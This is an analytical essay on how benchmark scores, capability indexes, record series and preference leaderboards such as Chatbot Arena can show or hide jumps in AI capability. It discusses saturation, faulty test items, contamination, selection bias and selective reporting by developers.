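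Benchmarks and models develop together, which creates a further difficulty for an index. Designers write new tests to separate the models that exist at the time. If progress slowed but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, scores would still rise quickly from 0% to 100%. Item response theory can distinguish this from steady progress by estimating a steeper slope for the new tests, but it relies on the logistic curve being right for all of them.

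Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep when the fit doesn't penalise extreme values. Many of the newer benchmarks test maths, coding and reasoning, which are the strengths of the reasoning models that appeared at about the same time. The index may therefore have tilted towards those models, which could explain part of the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, because the fit may have correctly accounted for the steeper slopes. The older benchmarks may also look shallow only because recent models score near their ceilings.

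Epoch AI claims only that a 10-point gain on its index should, in theory, be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about needn't rise in proportion. If the logistic curve fits, equal gains on the index are equal in the sense that they multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, wherever on the scale they occur. By the published slopes, a 10-point gain multiplies those odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2.2 on WeirdML. Lewis replies that this measures success at answering benchmark questions, and that its relation to more general capability remains unknown.

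Lizka puts more trust in measures with units of their own, such as time horizons, company profits from AI agents, and studies of how much faster people work with AI, than in the share of tasks solved in a mixed collection. Lizka also doubts that combining benchmarks cancels their distortions, since twenty similar benchmarks may provide only about three independent pieces of evidence. Lewis disagrees about time horizons. METR fits a logistic curve with the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty, and Lewis suspects that the time people need grows exponentially with how hard a task is for them. A steady rise in ability would then produce exponential growth in time horizons. METR estimated time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, and Lewis argues that if time horizons measured capability linearly, this one version update would be a bigger advance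 than all earlier progress in AI.

Money also has clear units, and Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option, though they bring their own distortions. One reader of his essay noted that Anthropic's revenue, if extrapolated, would match the rest of the world economy in about three years. Another questioned Lewis's standard, because even temperature has no obviously correct scale. For someone building a quantum computer, a one-degree change near absolute zero is very different from one at room temperature. Scientists choose a scale that helps them predict the outcomes they need, and keep checking that it does.

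Lewis concedes that some scales are better than others. Capability is surely more nearly proportional to the index than to the index raised to the 250th power, and people can often tell a large gap from a small one without a formula. This matters for jumps because a gap that is large compared with its neighbours can remain large after a moderate change of scale.

Take a hypothetical series that gains 2 index points with each release, except for one gain of 10. Epoch AI reported that when it launched the index, about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 10-point gain would quadruple the time horizon, and its increment in minutes would be about 12 times the previous one. It would stand out on either scale when it appeared. But each ordinary release adds 32% to the time horizon, so by the fifth release after the jump, an ordinary release would add more minutes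 than the jump did. A forecaster who fitted a distribution to the increments in minutes would find a long tail of a few very large recent values, even in a series with no jump.

Past increments help predict the next one only on a scale where their typical size doesn't keep growing or shrinking. For time horizons, that favours a logarithmic scale. But a forecaster could adjust the scale so much that the jump itself disappears. As with the partial-credit measures in the previous section, forecasters can guard against this by choosing the scale from earlier releases and applying it unchanged to the new release.

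## What real jumps can a full or averaged benchmark hide?

A forecaster with a well-chosen scale can still miss a jump if the score hardly moves when ability rises sharply. This happens most often through saturation. How much a gain of 2 logits adds to the score depends on where the model starts:

| Score before | Score after a gain of 2 logits | Increment (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6 |
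| 10% | 45% | 35 |
| 50% | 88% | 38 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 8.5 |
| 98% | 99.7% | 1.7 |

Suppose successive models score 50%, 70%, 90% and 98.5%. The last gain is the smallest in percentage points, so it would look like a slowdown. In logits, the gains are 0.85, 1.35 and 2.0, so the last is the largest.

Ho and colleagues expect o1 and o3, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, to get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, the pronoun test that anchors their scale. At high reasoning effort, the two models are 0.23 units apart on that scale, or about five months of progress at the usual rate. Under the logistic formula, that gap is less than two points on WinoGrande. Many other benchmarks are also saturated. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites a survey that found saturation in nearly half of sixty benchmarks, more often in older ones than in newer ones.

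A benchmark can also hide gains among systems that score near the bottom of its range. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. The systems had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Because the test is so small, those zeros give little information about how far apart the four systems are.

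### Faulty items lower the ceiling

Forecasters can partly undo saturation by converting scores to logits, but this works only if a perfect model would score 100%. If the tests for some items reject correct answers, the curve levels off earlier. If guessing earns some credit, the curve also starts above zero:

expected score = g + (c − g) / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here g is the score from guessing and c is the highest score a perfect model could get. Suppose 30% of the items are impossible and guessing earns nothing, so c is 70%. A model that improves from 90% to 98.5% on the solvable items goes from 63% to 69% on the whole test. The usual logit conversion of the whole-test scores gives a gain of 0.27, while the gain on the solvable items is 2.

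OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 software problems and keeping 500 of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that 59.4% had faults serious enough to make the problem extremely difficult or impossible.

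In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution that the description did not mention. For example, the tests for a problem in pylint, a program that checks Python code, load a function by the name `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, a problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three.

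The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard and amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%. In the six months before the audit, the record rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, which looked like a slowdown after the early leaps. If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, the two record holders would have solved 90% and 97% of the other 418. That would be a gain of about 1.25 logits, compared with 0.35 from the raw scores.

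### When models have seen the answers

Some models passed faulty problems, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the web framework involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's items or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench problems come from public code repositories, which developers also use for training. To test for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced specific details of some problems. Gemini reproduced one fix, including its line numbers, from a prompt containing only the problem's identifier. GPT-5 could see the correct fixes while it asked,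 so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not leaked too much in the strongest cases. OpenAI did not estimate what share of the 500 problems each model remembered, so nobody can subtract the effect from the scores.

Passes on faulty problems could be numerous enough to reverse the interpretation of the record. GPT-5.2's 31 unlikely successes are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the record gained in six months. If the newer record holder had passed 31 faulty problems and the older one none, both would have solved about 90% of the sound problems, and the whole rise would have come from the faulty ones. The same six-point rise could therefore hide a substantial gain in ability or reflect no gain at all, and only the results on individual problems could show which.

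OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken.

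Some of these faults raise scores, because tests that check too little can pass an incomplete fix. This was the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and agents for 4.1%. If models failed all the other faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 75% by the engineers' count and 77% by the agents'. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some tasks with unfair tests or misleading prompts, perhaps by guessing a hidden requirement from the surrounding code. Counting faulty tasks therefore gives only a rough estimate of the highest possible score.

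### How a corrected test creates a false jump

Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem in FrontierMath, but when Epoch AI gave a random sample a second review, it found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The final figure was 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June, after correcting 135 problems and removing 12, which left 338.

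The errors cast doubt on an earlier estimate of what models could do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) found that 165 of the 290 private problems in the first three tiers, or 57%, had been solved by at least one model in at least one run. It estimated that this figure would not pass 70% even with unlimited runs. It allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and concluded that another 20% were probably beyond the models of the time.

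The later review found errors in 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, so only 57% had no known error. Models had solved the same share, but this may be a coincidence, since the problems they solved need not be the ones with no known error. Still, errors in the answer key may account for part of what looked like a limit on the models.

The correction caused a large step in the series. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, gives GPT-5.5 about 35% on the old version of Tier 4, the hardest set, and about 72.5% on the new one. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives GPT-5.5 about 75% on the new version and Fable 5 88%. A chart joining GPT-5.5's old score to Fable 5's new one would show a rise of about 53 points, with about 40 coming from the new version of the test and 13 from the better model.

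By a rough count, the corrections could account for nearly all of GPT-5.5's gain. Its 35% on the old version is about 17 of 48 private problems. Epoch AI removed seven Tier 4 problems and corrected twelve. If GPT-5.5 solved its original 17 and all twelve corrected ones, it would score 29 out of the remaining 41, or 71%. The published scores are a problem or two higher, which ordinary variation between runs could explain.

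The Decoder also contrasts Fable 5's 88% with a score below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026. Any score published then would have come from the old version of the test, so the gap may come partly from the change of test.

### How an average dilutes a jump

Averaging can hide a jump even when every benchmark is sound and far from its ceiling. Suppose an index is the mean of ten benchmarks, and a new model raises one of them from 5% to 75% while the others stay the same. That benchmark gains 4 logits, but the index rises by only 7 points, the same as if all ten benchmarks had gained 7 points. If ordinary releases add 5 points to the index, give or take 2, this release would not look unusual.

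The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's strengths and weaknesses into one number, though it is not a simple mean. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the math-only version of the index but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version. The two-point overall lead hides both the math record and the software engineering deficit.

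Whether one index is enough depends partly on how closely the benchmarks move together. Zhu tested this on 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks of a public leaderboard. Four of the twelve were economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks with many tool calls.

Zhu first ran a structural test, using factor analysis to look for groups of benchmarks that vary together. Factor analysis explains the correlations between many scores by a few hidden quantities, called factors. A common rule keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variation than random data of the same size would produce. The first factor had a value of 9.53, well above its threshold of 1.79, but the second had 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. The rule therefore kept only one factor, and the economic benchmarks did not form a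 separate one.

The predictive test gave a different result. Zhu held out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation in the held-out scores, and the three factors explained 81%. This improvement was small but statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best. With decision-tree methods, which predicted less well, the average did better than the factors.

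These results are compatible because, with only 96 configurations, the structural rule keeps a second factor only if it is strong, while a weaker one can still improve predictions. Zhu recommends using both tests and reporting benchmarks separately alongside an index.

A forecaster can reasonably use a single index to summarize how capable models are overall, but it is poorly suited to finding a jump in one skill. Even the 77% overstates how well the index would track the change from one release to the next. The 96 configurations came out at different times, and newer models tend to be better at everything, so scores on all the benchmarks rise together. When Zhu removed the time trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range included no fall. Neighbouring releases are close in date, so more of the difference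 between them may be in particular skills.

### What evaluators do, and what it costs

Reporting results for each item can reveal a jump that the total hides. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI suggests separating gains on problems that some model has solved before, which it interprets as better reliability, from gains on problems that no model has solved. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes such a case. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the old version's 48 private problems, which raised the record from 19% to 31%. Earlier models had solved 13 problems between them, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those and four that no model had solved before.

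Results on individual problems can also help check for contamination. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has access to 28 of the Tier 4 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of those and ten of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, we would expect the model to have done better on those than on the held-back ones.

Comparisons of this kind depend on how many times testers ran the older models. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 in one run, but 46% at least once in 32 runs. A problem can therefore seem newly solvable because earlier models had too few attempts at it. Differences in tools and test setup matter too. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other system had, and it was the only one with web search. GPT-5.2 Pro's record came from a manual run on the ChatGPT website, because the usual test harness kept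 timing out.

Evaluators can also write harder items, which leaves room for the best scores to rise but puts many models at or near zero. The best score on Tier 4 in June was 88%, and the best on the Erdős problems is 3%. A series that switched from one to the other would fall by 85 points even as models improved. Item response theory could place the two tests on one scale, but evaluators can't tell from scores of zero how hard a test is.

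Dropping saturated benchmarks from an index changes how fast it rises as well as its level. Suppose an index averages four benchmarks, and two are stuck at 95% while the other two gain 8 points with every release. The average rises by 4 points per release. Without the two saturated benchmarks it rises by 8, so the rate of progress appears to double from the revision onward. Recalculating the whole history with the new selection avoids this, as long as the older models have scores on the remaining benchmarks.

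Smaller repairs cause smaller breaks in a benchmark's history. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the organization raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out of tokens. It reran only a selection of recent, strong models. In a trial of the larger budget, GPT-5's score on Tiers 1–3 had risen from 25% to 29%, though some of the gain may be noise from rerunning the model. In January 2026, Epoch AI repaired two Tier 4 problems, each worth about two percentage points. It regraded the saved answers to one because the grader had been at fault. It corrected the wording of the other and reran only the models that had scored over 10%.

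After a revision, evaluators often check whether models still rank in the same order, but this test is too weak for studying jumps. Zhu cites a price index for AI services built from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks suspected of contamination barely changed the order of the models (rank correlation 0.998), but it moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

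## What happens to a series when only the best result is kept?

Most published benchmark histories are record series, which plot only the models that beat every earlier score. Epoch AI and METR have both used them by default. A record series shows what the best available model could do on a given date. But every score contains random error, and the highest of several noisy scores is more likely to be too high than too low.

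Suppose that N models are equally able, and that the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The highest score falls below a given value only if all N scores do. This gives

average luck in the best score = σ × ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. The last column uses an error of 1.5 points, the typical rerun error on SWE-bench Verified:

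| Equally able models | Average luck in the best score | In points, if σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2σ | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.5σ | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.9σ | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 3.8 |

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives an upper limit of σ√(2 ln N), or 2.4σ for 20 models. The limit holds even if the candidates differ in ability, as long as the errors are not heavy-tailed.

If the equal models are put in order of release, the tenth is as likely as any of the others to have the highest score of the ten, so it sets a record with probability 1/10. *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (Franke, Wergen and Krug, 2010) gives the general rule that the nth model sets a record with probability 1/n, whatever the shape of the error distribution. The average number of records among n models is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or 3.6 for twenty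 models. A chart of the best score so far would show two or three improvements on the first score, which together add 2.8 points on average. This would look like progress with diminishing returns, although no model was better than the first.

### How much luck real leaders have

*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows that when several models take the same test, selection bias builds up while they are close in ability and becomes negligible once one has pulled ahead. A record that beats the previous one by 20 points therefore owes very little to selection, but a half-point lead could be mostly luck.

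Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect on 14 benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, they re-ranked all 173 entries on repeated random samples of about 270 of the 500 tasks. They measured how far each sample's winner scored above its own result on all 500 tasks, then scaled the excess down to match the full test. The two leaders were tied at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points.

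The inflation ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 points on a LiveBench test of instruction following, with 50 tasks and 81 models. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. To check the method, Xu and colleagues picked winners on one half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The average gap between the two scores was 2.4 points, and the correction reduced it to 0.7.

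The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the rises were smaller than the estimated 0.9 points of inflation. Those seven may still be real gains, because the record they beat was inflated too, and subtracting one score from the other cancels part of the inflation. The estimate covers only luck in which tasks are on the test. Xu and colleagues used one set of recorded answers, so luck from rerunning a model adds to the inflation they estimated.

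### What happens to the increments

When ability is rising, a record series usually gets the long-run slope right but distorts the steps. On the hypothetical benchmark from the first section, every release adds exactly 2 points and the error has a standard deviation of 1.5. By Franke and colleagues' formula for records with a steady trend, about 81% of releases set a record once the series is well under way, and the rest don't appear on the chart. The records still climb by 2 points per release in the long run, so the average step between them is 2/0.81, or about 2.5 points. A forecaster who treats each record as one release would overestimate the gain per release by almost a quarter.

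Increments in a record series cannot be negative. Erdil and Sevilla's model of record improvements depends on this because it takes the logarithm of each improvement. But falls in a series are useful evidence of measurement error. In the hypothetical benchmark, increments between successive releases have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and deleting the negative ones reduces it to about 1.7, which makes the scores look more precise than they are.

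A lucky record also delays the next one. Suppose a release scores 3 points too high and its successor is truly 2 points better. The successor sets a record only if its own error is above +1 point, which has a 25% chance, compared with the usual 81%. The chart would probably show a jump followed by a flat stretch.

The next record is then measured from a score that was too high. In the first section's worked example, release 5 was truly 4 points better than release 3, but it beat release 3's lucky record by only 2.4. An unlucky record has the opposite effect. Release 2 set a record even though its score was 1.2 points too low, which helped make release 3's true gain of 2 points look like 5.3.

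Franke and colleagues found the same tendency in simulations with a steady trend. For most of the error distributions they tried, two records in a row were rarer than they would be if records were independent, and the effect weakened as the trend became steeper.

Measurement noise reduces the number of records when progress is fast, but produces records even when there is no progress. Edery, Kostinski and colleagues (2013), in *Record-breaking statistics for random walks in the presence of measurement error*, studied an intermediate case, a quantity that moves up or down at random from its last position. Noise increased the number of records, while requiring each record to beat the previous maximum by a margin reduced it. For one common distribution of step sizes, a margin equal to the average step size left 37% of the records.

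A margin would also prevent many false records in a benchmark series, but it would miss small real gains. The noise result applies less well to benchmarks, because Edery and colleagues compared each noisy reading with the true earlier positions. On a leaderboard, a lucky score raises the score that later models must beat, so noise should create fewer false records than in their simulations.

Epoch AI's index shows how narrow some records are. Epoch AI lists about 120 models released between September 2024 and early June 2026, of which 13 set a record. The 12 steps between these records average 2.2 points, but three are smaller than 0.8:

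| New record | Previous record | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | o3 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.29 |
| Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.77 |

Claude Fable 5's value was 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 161.1 and Claude Opus 5 reached 161.6, so neither set a record, although the intervals overlap heavily. A METR researcher makes a similar point about time horizons in a note (METR, 2026), arguing that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the previous best or 20% above it.

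### Why frequent releases look like faster progress

*On the records* (2017) notes that records can be set more often even while the record value improves more slowly, as seems to have happened in some speed skating events. The number of records set in a year is therefore a poor measure of progress.

More frequent releases can also raise the record. If developers go from releasing five equally able models a year to twenty, luck adds 2.8 points to the year's best score instead of 1.7, again with an error of 1.5. That is about half a point for each doubling in the number of models. If the number of releases per year then stays constant, the extra luck stops growing and the slope returns to normal.

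A delay between progress and release has a larger effect. Suppose developers' best internal systems improve by one point a month. The best public score is then 3 points behind on average if they release a model every six months, and half a point behind if they release monthly. Switching from six-month to monthly releases therefore raises the average public score by 2.5 points, on top of the real gain.

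Release schedules also differ between developers. For eight large developers, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) found median gaps of 2.6 to 4.8 months between advances. OpenAI and Anthropic advanced fastest, which fits their frequent releases. Developers with short gaps get more chances at a lucky score, and their improvements reach the chart sooner.

### Epoch AI's four versions of the data

The four versions of the data behind Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis correct different things:

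| Version | What it contains | What it corrects | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records at release | Every model that beat all earlier ones | Weaker models no longer pull the trend down | Lucky winners, no falls, more points in busy periods |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Models enter whatever their score, so falls stay visible | Random error, differences in speciality, missing records from other developers |
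| Daily maximum | The best score so far, for every day | Each month has equal weight | Lucky winners, and faster apparent progress when releases are frequent |
| Daily interpolation | A straight line from each record to the next | Frequent releases no longer look like faster progress | Lucky winners, and jumps that turn into ramps |

GPT-5.1 scored 149.6 on the index, just below GPT-5's 150, so the record series leaves it out. A series of all named releases would show it as a small fall. The two daily versions differ in how they fill the time between records. The record rose from o3-pro's 147.5 on 10 June 2025 to GPT-5's 150 on 7 August. The daily maximum stays flat for those 58 days and then rises by 2.5 points, while the interpolated version rises by 0.04 points a day.

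Interpolation can erase the jumps a forecaster is looking for, though it suits the study of long trends. If a model beats a 100-day-old record by 10 points, the interpolated series gains 0.1 points a day and no single day stands out. Each value between two records also depends on the score of a model that nobody had released yet. The 58 daily values in the example come from two scores, so they carry much less information than 58 separate measurements. When Epoch AI tested how stable its results were, it partly allowed for this by deleting blocks of days, each a tenth of the data, rather than single days.

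Three of the four versions start from the same records. Their agreement on Epoch AI's broad conclusions is good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on how the gaps are filled. That agreement is weaker evidence about a single large step, because a lucky record would appear in all three. The named releases are the most useful check on such a step because they include the next models, which didn't beat the record.

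Even a chart of every tested model can be selective. According to the post *How to game the METR plot*, METR adds only models it thinks are likely to push the frontier, so models that would have scored lower than earlier ones may never get a score.

### Choosing the best result before publication

Selection can also happen within a single model's score. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* says the index uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort and the company hosting the model, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. More effort often does raise scores. But if four settings were equally good, the best of the four scores would be about one standard deviation too high on average. If newer models offer more settings than older ones, this adds a small upward trend that the named-releases version doesn't remove.

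Choosing the best-scoring of several harnesses inflates results in the same way. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, agents attempted 48 planning tasks, and a single run's score had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If a developer tries five equally good harnesses once each and keeps the best, luck alone will raise the best score by an expected 2.7 points. Averaging four runs of each harness would halve this gain. Testing the chosen harness on new tasks shows whether a gain is real, and the researchers set aside 72 tasks for this.

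Some cases of selective reporting by developers are public. When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it reported a score of 93.3 on that year's AIME maths competition. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) explains that the model tried each problem 64 times and its most frequent answer counted. With one try it scored 77.3. OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort, the rival in the comparison, scored 86.6, so the choice of method turned a 9-point deficit into a 7-point lead. *Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks?* (2025) cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out that nobody outside the companies knew how much computing each model had needed for its best score.

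Meta's Llama 4 is an example of choosing between models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Meta's private testing on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, is a related case. A series built from such scores combines the best results of several models, so it describes a model that nobody could use.

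The released version of OpenAI's o3 did worse on FrontierMath than OpenAI had first implied, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. A chart that used the announced figure would show a record that was too high for the public model and dated months before its release.

Developers can also leave benchmarks out. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found that model families often report different benchmarks, and that the set can change between releases in the same family. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that this lets a company publish only the tests its model does well on. But a missing score doesn't prove that the model did badly. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came without scores on MMLU and MATH-500, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) attributes many such gaps to saturation, while allowing that cost or strategy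 can also play a part.

Some developers publish unflattering comparisons. Onyx Digital Intelligence's blog post *The table was honest* examined xAI's launch table for Grok 4.6, which used the best available score for each competitor. Competitors led on seven of the ten benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues' comparison of reported and unreported benchmarks wouldn't detect such cases. They counted a benchmark as reported if any leading developer had ever published a score on it, so their comparison could reveal a general habit of choosing favourable tests but not one company giving its own model 64 tries.

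Independent testing is a better safeguard. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects other scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are good for the developer. Scores for 14 of the 59 benchmarks in the index come from developers' own reports. These are mostly older tests such as MMLU and WinoGrande, so selective reporting should affect the early part of the series more than recent models.

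Testers can also fix the conditions in advance. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares three successive Claude Opus models and three successive GPT-5 models with the same agent software, prompts and computing budgets. This prevents anyone from picking the best setting for each release, but it may understate the abilities of a new model that needs a larger budget.

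## How far can preference leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena be trusted as a series?

On a preference leaderboard, users write the questions and judge the answers, so the questions and the judging change from day to day. Independent testers, by contrast, can fix a benchmark's items and conditions before a new model arrives. The best-known preference leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, began as an academic project and, according to *Arena (AI platform)*, opened in April 2023. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Forecasters like the resulting ratings because there is no answer key to leak and no maximum score, so a better model can always beat the current leader.

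### From votes to ratings

The Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. Each model i has a strength πᵢ, and

probability that i beats j = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

This is the item response formula S/(S + T) with an opponent in place of an item. The operators choose the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. They then convert each strength to a rating:

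rating = 400 × log₁₀(πᵢ) + constant

The scale comes from Elo, the chess rating system that the Arena used at first. Elo updates ratings after each game, while the Bradley-Terry model fits all the votes at once. Only the gap between two ratings has a meaning:

| Lead in points | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

A 50-point lead, which would make headlines, means that voters prefer the leader in four contests out of seven.

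The margin of error in a model's rating depends mainly on the number of votes. If its opponents are of similar strength, their ratings are known exactly and there are no ties, the standard error after n votes is about 347/√n points. The 95% interval is then about 22 points either side after 1,000 votes, 12 after 3,000 and 7 after 10,000. LMArena, as the leaderboard was later called, requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model and reports that most models collect more (LMArena, 2025).

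### Why a rating can move when the model doesn't

The scale's zero point is a convention, as it was for Ho and colleagues' capability scale. The operators set it by giving Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, a rating of 1,114. If Mixtral's estimated strength falls relative to the other models, all their ratings rise together. This shift doesn't change the gaps between models within one version of the leaderboard, but it creates a step in a series that combines ratings saved on different dates.

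Changes in the mix of prompts can also alter the rating gaps between models. Suppose a model beats Mixtral 64% of the time on hard prompts and 50% of the time on easy ones. If 20% of prompts are hard, it leads by about 20 points. If 60% are hard, it leads by about 59 points, although neither model has changed.

The mix of prompts has changed a great deal. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Maths and coding prompts also became more common.

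Changes in the prompts distort rankings more when old models have left. The Bradley-Terry model can compare two models that never faced each other by using their shared opponents, but it assumes that all the contests were of the same kind. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two types of task, with model B beating model D 90% of the time on the first type and 20% on the second. The contests moved gradually from the first type to the second, and the final ranking depended on whether D stayed in or retired halfway. If D retired, its early losses still counted in B's favour, with no later contests to offset them. On Chatbot Arena itself, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, while the operators' code listed only 47 as retired.

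Careless voters also narrow the measured gaps between models. If 10% of votes are random, a true lead of 50 points shrinks to about 45, and one of 200 points to about 176. Filtering out these voters therefore widens all the gaps.

### How few votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how many votes one would have to delete to change the leader. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes, and refitted the ratings to check the result.

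Deleting two of the 57,477 votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset changed which model ranked first. Both votes were losses by the second-place model, GPT-4-1106-preview, one to Vicuna-13b, which ranked 43rd, and the other to a model ranked 45th. Without them, it overtook GPT-4-0125-preview. Unexpected results have the most influence because the ranking model had assigned them a low probability.

Other datasets were sturdier:

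| Dataset | Votes or games deleted to change the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

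Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is stable because of its 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. It also compares only six models, so the scores of adjacent models can be further apart.

The result for Chatbot Arena mostly reflects how close the two leaders were. For a model with 3,000 votes, deleting one surprising loss raises the rating by about 0.2 points, so a lead that disappears after two deletions was well under a point for any model with that many votes. Larger leads take far more deletions to erase. If two models met 3,000 times and one won 57% of the contests, which is a lead of about 50 points, producing a tie would require deleting about 430 of its wins, or one vote in seven. The study therefore supports ignoring changes of leader but gives little reason to doubt a 50-point step.

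Deliberate manipulation is a separate risk. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, changed the top of the ranking.

### Private variants and the best of many

Singh and colleagues are mostly from Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They combined several sources covering two million contests between January 2024 and April 2025. Between January and March 2025, they found Meta testing 27 unreleased models under code names before the launch of Llama 4, and Google testing 10. A developer could see the private scores, release the best-scoring variant, and leave the other scores unpublished.

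*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated a family of model variants with an average rating of 1,200 and found that the highest rating among 20 variants was about 50 points above that of a single submission. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of their own model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the real leaderboard. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

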